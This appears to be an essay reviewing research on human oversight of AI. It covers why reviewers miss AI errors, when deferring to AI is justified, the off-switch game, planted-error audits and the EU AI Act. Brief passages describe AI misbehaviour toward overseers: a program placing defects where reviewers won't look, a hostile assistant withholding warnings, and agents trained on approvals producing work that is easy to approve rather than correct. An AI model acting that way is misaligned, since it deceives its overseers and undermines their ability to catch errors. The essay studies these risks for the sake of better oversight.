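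An explanation can also save time while making errors harder to catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by a second AI. The table shows the share of wrong facts each group caught, as implied by the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

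| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Trust in the answering AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 40% | 5.4 |

When people had the explanation instead of the full article, they took little more than half as long to make correct judgements but caught only about half as many errors. They also trusted the answering AI more, even though they were told in the instructions that a different AI had written the explanation.

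Over-crediting would explain this pattern, but so would the other two accounts. People in the explanation group had less evidence, because they couldn't see the article and the second AI had been told to justify the answer it was given. Acceptance rose most for complicated answers such as lists and summaries, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have been avoiding the effort of checking them. Accepting more answers may have raised people's trust, because someone who finds little wrong with a system's work may conclude that the system is accurate.

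### What the studies did not measure

None of these studies asked people how deeply they thought the system reasoned. Shaw and Nave, like Irons and colleagues, measured trust with short questionnaires. Dissanayake and colleagues measured programmers' confidence in their finished code and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it. Palod and colleagues asked about confidence, trust and the helpfulness of explanations. Park and colleagues asked about agreement and trust, and Recchia and colleagues asked how likely each answer was to be right.

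These measures are related to believed depth but can't replace it. People can trust a pocket calculator completely without thinking that it reasons. Someone might trust a chatbot because it has usually been right before or because a friend recommended it. A reviewer might also think that a system reasons very deeply but sometimes makes careless mistakes, and so check everything it does.

The studies best support the explanation that reviewers miss errors because of their own limits. Skilled programmers fixed more silent defects, success depended heavily on the type of defect, and paying people to investigate for 20 minutes did not help them outperform the AI. It is much harder to tell whether reviewers over-credit the AI or are deterred by the effort of checking, because both can explain why a programmer makes only a general check, why people who trust AI follow more of its wrong answers,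 and why pay and feedback together reduce the number of wrong answers people follow.

### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could combine the earlier tests of cost and belief with a test of people's own limits. Suppose people review an assistant's code to earn points they can exchange for money. The assistant's changes contain a silent defect 8% of the time, and a reviewer who accepts a defective change loses 1,000 points. She can pay 30 points for the chance to check a change. Three reviewers never do, each for a different reason.

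The first reviewer overestimates the assistant and thinks only 3% of its changes are defective, so a check that catches half the defects seems worth 15 points. The second knows the true rate but would catch only a fifth of the defects, so a check is worth 16 points. The third also knows the true rate and would catch half the defects, which makes a check worth 40 points, but she finds checking so tedious that its total cost to her is 50 points.

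Each treatment in the table changes one thing. The information corrects reviewers' beliefs about how deeply the assistant reasons and how often it errs. The training lets everyone catch half the defects. The last treatment lowers the fee to 18 points. Each cell gives the benefit the reviewer expects from a check, then its cost to her.

| Why she does not check | No treatment | Information | Training | Lower fee |
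|---|---|---|---|---|
| She over-credits the assistant | 15, 30: accepts | 40, 30: checks | 15, 30: accepts | 15, 18: accepts |
| She finds few defects | 16, 30: accepts | 16, 30: accepts | 40, 30: checks | 16, 18: accepts |
| She finds checking tedious | 40, 50: accepts | 40, 50: accepts | 40, 50: accepts | 40, 38: checks |

Each treatment changes the behaviour of only one reviewer. If people were randomly assigned to the four conditions, the increase in checking under each treatment would show how many had stopped checking for the reason that treatment addresses.

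The researchers would need to record whether people buy a check separately from whether they find the defect, since most of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers checked and many still missed the defect. If each person made one decision, the researchers would also need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in checking from 25% to 40%. Palod and colleagues had 25 per group.

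To measure over-crediting, the researchers would need tasks in which depth can be counted. In a booking system, for example, cancelling one class might free a room, which moves another class, which changes a third person's bill. The researchers could record how many of these consequences the assistant followed and pay reviewers to estimate that number accurately. The difference between the estimated and actual numbers would measure over-crediting directly. This method covers depth in solving a problem. To study strategic depth, which involves anticipating another person, the researchers could use a program that places defects where it predicts the reviewer won't look, and let reviewers either check its work or reject it outright.

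The information treatment would have to avoid hinting at where the defects are, because a hint would also make them easier to find. The researchers should also ask reviewers, before and after the treatment, how many defects they expect and what share they think they would catch, since the information could change either estimate.

Another comparison would show whether depth matters in itself. The researchers could use two assistants, one that follows a single consequence and one that follows five, and select changes so that 8% from each assistant are defective and the defects are equally easy to find. They would tell reviewers all of this. If reviewers still checked the deeper assistant's work less often, they would be deferring to its depth despite knowing it made just as many errors. If they checked both equally often, believed depth would probably affect checking only by changing how many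 errors people expect and how many they think they can find.

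## When deference is justified and how to keep it so

If a system is right more often than its overseer, she will usually do better by accepting its answer over her own. But she has to rely on her own estimate of its accuracy, and if she thinks the system reasons more deeply than it does, that estimate will probably be too high.

### When the two answers conflict

Suppose the programmer and her assistant each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a function handles two simultaneous retries correctly. The assistant is right with probability s and the programmer with probability h, and their errors are independent.

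With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. The probability that only the assistant is right is s(1 − h), and the probability that only the programmer is right is h(1 − s). When they disagree, the chance that the assistant is right is therefore

s(1 − h) / [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]

This is more than one half whenever s is greater than h. The table gives the results for a programmer who is right 70% of the time.

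| Assistant's accuracy | How often they disagree | Chance that the assistant is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32% | 89% |
| 80% | 38% | 63% |
| 60% | 46% | 39% |

Suppose she believes the assistant is 95% accurate when it is really 80% accurate. She overestimates it, but if she can only choose between its answer and her own, she should still choose the assistant's. Deferring is wrong only if the assistant's accuracy is below her own 70%.

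Her mistake affects checking much sooner. When she and the assistant disagree, she thinks the assistant has an 11% chance of being wrong, but the real chance is 37%. If an error costs $1,000 and a check finds half of all errors, a check seems worth about $55 but is worth $184. If the check costs $100, she skips it and gives up an average of $84 each time they disagree.

The programmer's accuracy also varies from question to question. If she has a 95% chance of being right about a piece of code she knows well, an assistant with 80% accuracy has only a 17% chance of being right when it contradicts her. People seem to take their own confidence into account. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which the participant's first answer differed from an AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when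 their confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and 35.9% of the time when it was at the highest. This is sensible if their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy.

### When both make the same mistakes

Errors are often not independent, because a question that is hard for a person may be hard for the system too. Let b be the probability that both are wrong. The chance that the assistant is right when they disagree is then

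(1 − h − b) / [(1 − h − b) + (1 − s − b)]

If the assistant is right 80% of the time and the programmer 70%, they will both be wrong 6% of the time if their errors are independent. If they are instead both wrong 15% of the time, they disagree on 20% of questions rather than 38%, and the assistant is right in 75% of those disagreements rather than 63%. This strengthens the case for deferring to the assistant when they disagree, but it makes agreement less reassuring, because the chance that both are wrong when they agree rises from about 10% to 19%. A programmer who checks only when she disagrees with the assistant will miss all of these errors.

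*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) provides some evidence that people and AI tend to err on the same questions. Its 400 participants answered questions before seeing advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had selected to be right half the time. On questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam, participants were at first right 36.0% of the time. If their errors and the AI's had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right on 68% of the questions, but the actual figure was 62.1%. After seeing the advice, participants were right 46.1% of the time, less than the 50% they would have reached by accepting every answer from the AI.

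### The off-switch game

A system may also have to decide whether to defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to benefit a human but is unsure how much she would value an action. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off, which is also worth 0.

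Suppose the robot estimates that the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth -20. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If she always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 8 on average, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. In general, waiting for a human who never errs can't make the expected result worse.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability m, waiting is worth 8 − 12m, so the robot should wait only if m is below one third. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5m, so it should wait only if m is below about 9.5%. If it is certain the action is good, it should act whenever there is any chance she would stop it by mistake.

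Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. They describe the robot's belief about the action's value, U, by a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore most useful when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions depend closely on what the action is worth. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

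A robot with exaggerated doubts would accept correction but be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates her preferences to the robot. If she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

These results depend on the human judging the action for herself. Suppose she wrongly thinks the robot knows more than she does and approves whatever it proposes. Her approval is then unrelated to the action's value, so π′ is zero. In the example with an 80% chance of a good action, waiting for her approval is worth 4, the same as acting without it.

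Her mistake can also make things worse than having no human involved. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20. Acting is worth −5 on average, so a robot working alone would switch itself off. A robot that expects careful review will propose the action, because waiting for a careful human's decision is worth 5 on average. If she approves everything, the average result is −5. Each is relying on the other's judgement, and neither has established that the action is safe. Similarly, a coding assistant might submit code it is unsure about because it expects the programmer to review it.

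### When only the system knows about a danger

In the off-switch game, the human has information that the robot lacks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds information that only the robot has. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to the human operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors can detect the damaged bracket, but the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of danger.

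On average the action is worth 49 to her, so she would approve it. She would intervene only if she thought the chance of danger was above 34%. Asking her carries a penalty of 100. If the robot expects her to approve anyway, it has no reason to ask, and it goes ahead even when it knows the bracket is damaged.

The operator and the robot would both do better if they agreed that the robot would ask only when it had detected danger. She would then stop the action whenever it asked, however likely she had thought danger was. Tong calculates that this arrangement would gain them an average of 96, allowing for the robot's uncertainty about what the operator values.

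Over-crediting would correspond to underestimating the chance of danger, which Tong doesn't discuss. If the real chance is 40%, the action loses 78 on average, but an operator who believes the chance is 30% will still approve it. A credible warning would correct her in time, but an assistant can't warn her about a silent defect it hasn't noticed, and a hostile assistant could choose not to. In Tong's arrangement, silence means that the action is safe, because the robot always knows the state of the bracket. A programmer who read her assistant's silence the same way would again be over-crediting it.

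The operator can also learn from accidents. A damaged bracket would cause a visible accident 90% of the time, so she would learn quickly. When outcomes are less revealing, the time she needs depends on her initial belief. By Tong's approximation, an operator who initially puts the chance of danger at 1% needs about 70% more observations to reach the 34% threshold than one who starts at 5%.

### Judging before seeing the answer

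An overseer needs her own opinion to apply the disagreement formula, and seeing the system's answer may change that opinion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Part of each gap may come from correct suggestions improving the radiologists' ratings, rather than wrong ones misleading them.

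An obvious remedy is to have people record their own answers before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice: a button they had to press to see it, and a 30-second wait. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

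When the AI was wrong, participants using these three designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw its advice and explanation immediately. They identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People without any AI identified it 49% of the time on the same questions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the improvement can't be attributed specifically to judging first.

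Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57% with the three designs and 56% with immediate advice. Since a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. With the designs, participants caught more errors but apparently rejected more correct advice. They also found the designs more complex than immediate advice.

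Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested more directly whether people judge better before seeing an AI's assessment or after. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen its assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. But when people then had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, 43.2% of those who had judged first were right, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the assessment first, and this difference was not statistically significant.

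So judging first produced much better first judgements, but many people then abandoned them. Few fully adopted the AI's error. Across both groups, 17% accepted its assessment and about 45% chose a "medium" probability of guilt. Judging first also made people's first judgements less accurate in the two cases where the AI was right. Of the people who had not yet seen its assessments, 35.1% judged both cases correctly, compared with 63.2% of those who had.

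If the system is better than the overseer, judging first may not help. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 70 American doctors and a customised GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they consulted it from the start. The last two scores did not differ significantly. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first. The paper gives two figures for the AI alone, 87% and 90%.

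Doctors who answered before consulting the AI took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who consulted it first, a difference that could have been due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. The researchers also saw signs that the doctors' answers had influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. To keep the two opinions independent, the AI would also have to answer without seeing the doctor's.

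Asking people questions about an AI's work has less support, and it is hard to recommend on the evidence from one recent experiment. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. They conclude that questions about a plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But those questions did significantly better only than questions about what would happen if a step changed. They did not do significantly better than asking no questions. The researchers also report that, after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered the questions about assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that people who answered no questions had.

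Another way to preserve independent judgement is to give people part of a problem without showing them the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared this with showing people the AI's two most likely answers on 122 low-confidence questions. Seeing the two answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the 76 it had answered incorrectly. Working on parts of the problem did not produce this imbalance. The paper interprets the imbalance as over-reliance, but seeing the two answers apparently did not make people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

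If the programmer records her own answers first, she can also use them to test her opinion of the assistant's accuracy. If their errors are independent, she should disagree with a 95% accurate assistant on 32% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 46%. For an 80% chance of detecting that the assistant's accuracy is 60% rather than 95%, she would need about 90 questions. Detecting that it is 80% rather than 95% would take nearly 500. Shared errors would make the test less reliable because they reduce disagreement, which makes the assistant look more accurate than it is.

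### Planted errors and random audits

An employer can measure how many errors an overseer catches by planting known errors in some of a system's outputs, then removing any she misses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as a way to notice when an overseer's judgement is deteriorating, so that she can take a break, change tasks or get more training. They do not estimate how many more real errors overseers would catch as a result.

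The results could correct an overseer who has stopped checking because she underestimates her own ability to find errors. They would be imprecise at first. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Unless she eventually learns which errors were planted, she may think the system is worse than it is and reject sound work.

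Planted errors can also make checking more worthwhile. The programmer who thinks her assistant errs 3% of the time expects a check that costs $20 to return only $15. Her employer could plant errors in another 5% of changes and pay her $400 for each one she finds. If a check catches half of them, it would return another $10 on average, for a total of $25, giving her a reason to check even though her opinion of the assistant is the same. The closest evidence that this could work is that programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after feedback on their first three tasks, although they had also had more practice by then.

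A random audit, in which someone thoroughly checks a random sample of outputs, measures the system's error rate. Suppose a programmer believes that 3% of an AI system's changes contain defects, and the company audits 200 changes at $100 each and finds 16 defects. The estimated error rate is 8%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 13%, so the programmer's figure is too low. The audits cost $20,000, but they also prevent $16,000 in losses if they take place before release. With an accurate belief, the programmer gains an average of $20 per change by checking, which recovers the remaining $4,000 after 200 changes.

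The sample has to include outputs that the overseer accepted without hesitation, because shared errors would be among them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance. An overseer who fears this may reject sound work more often to protect herself.

### Error rates for each kind of task

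A single accuracy figure can be correct and still mislead. Suppose an assistant is right 97.5% of the time on routine work, which makes up four fifths of its output, and 60% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 90%. Using only the overall figure, a programmer who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of work would conclude that the assistant is right in 79% of their disagreements. It is actually right in 94% of their disagreements about routine work and 39% of those about the rest, so she should trust her own answer on non-routine work.

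Reporting a separate rate for each kind of task corrects this belief, but it requires more data. If a company divides 200 audits equally among ten kinds of task, each gets only 20. If the real error rate for one kind is 8%, a set of 20 has a 19% chance of containing no errors, and the company could wrongly report that the assistant is perfect at that kind of task.

Officials sometimes don't see even an overall rate. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, but only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The interface doesn't show the 18% figure, so officials probably don't know it. However, the 3.2% figure covers all of the system's assessments, and many of its lower-risk assessments may be right.

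Even an accurate rate doesn't tell people which answers are wrong, as the results of Recchia and colleagues' freelancers showed.

### Outputs that make errors easier to find

A system could instead produce work that is easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model's written justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It also gives equal weight to answers the reader could judge correctly without the justification and answers the reader couldn't. A reader who accepts every answer therefore doesn't score higher when the model is more accurate.

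In a comparison of seven models, with other language models as readers, the more accurate models tended to give justifications that were less useful for checking. The difference was concentrated in wrong answers. If this is also true of human readers, a more accurate system may make fewer errors but leave its overseer less able to find them. Both changes would make checking less worthwhile, so an overseer may be right to stop, even though each remaining error would do as much harm as before.

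Zhu and colleagues also asked 19 students to judge mathematics answers. The students judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. The difference is small, and the students may have been able to solve many of the problems themselves.

Changing the style of a justification or adding expressions of confidence did not consistently help, but two other methods did. For mathematics, a model compared its solution with several alternatives and rewrote the justification to expose inconsistencies. For factual questions, it added the results of an outside fact-check. Both methods give the reader new information, but they require extra computation or a reliable source to check against. A similar approach for the programmer might be to have the assistant supply a test for simultaneous retries along with its explanation.

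### Article 14 and the loss of skill

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine and employment. As Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the oversight required by Article 14 is meant to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output and to disregard or override it.

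The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for many of these systems, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The date that now applies depends on whether that proposal became law.

An overseer who knows about automation bias may still be unable to find an error. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends on how easy the errors are to detect, how capable the overseer is, and whether her interventions work. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

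Mitchell and colleagues made the stronger argument in August 2026 that current AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, weaken the abilities their overseers need. An agent produces more intermediate work than a person can follow and repeatedly asks for approval, so she begins to approve without paying close attention. As she does less of the work herself, she loses skill and understands less of what the agent is doing. If developers then train agents on her approvals, they may reward work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

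They argue that people won't adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because search engines return results for people to evaluate, while agents take actions and are improving too quickly for people to catch up. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because tired or unskilled overseers can't make good use of them. Finally, they reject the idea that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, since this assumes future progress and current training relies partly on human approval.

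The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, short experiments and self-reports. This evidence does not establish how quickly overseers of AI agents lose skill, or whether the loss outweighs improvements in the agents.

The disagreement formula shows why such a loss could be hard to notice. If the programmer's accuracy falls from 70% to 60% while her assistant's stays at 80%, the chance that the assistant is right when they disagree rises from 63% to 73%. Deferring becomes a better choice, but only because she has become worse at the work. She could review her decisions, correctly conclude that she was right to defer more often, and still not notice that her accuracy had fallen.

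Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do some of their work without AI. This would help the programmer keep her skills and give her a current estimate of her own accuracy. Using the earlier figures, writing a change herself costs $150 and checking the assistant's version costs $60, so writing one change in 20 herself would add an average of $4.50 per change.
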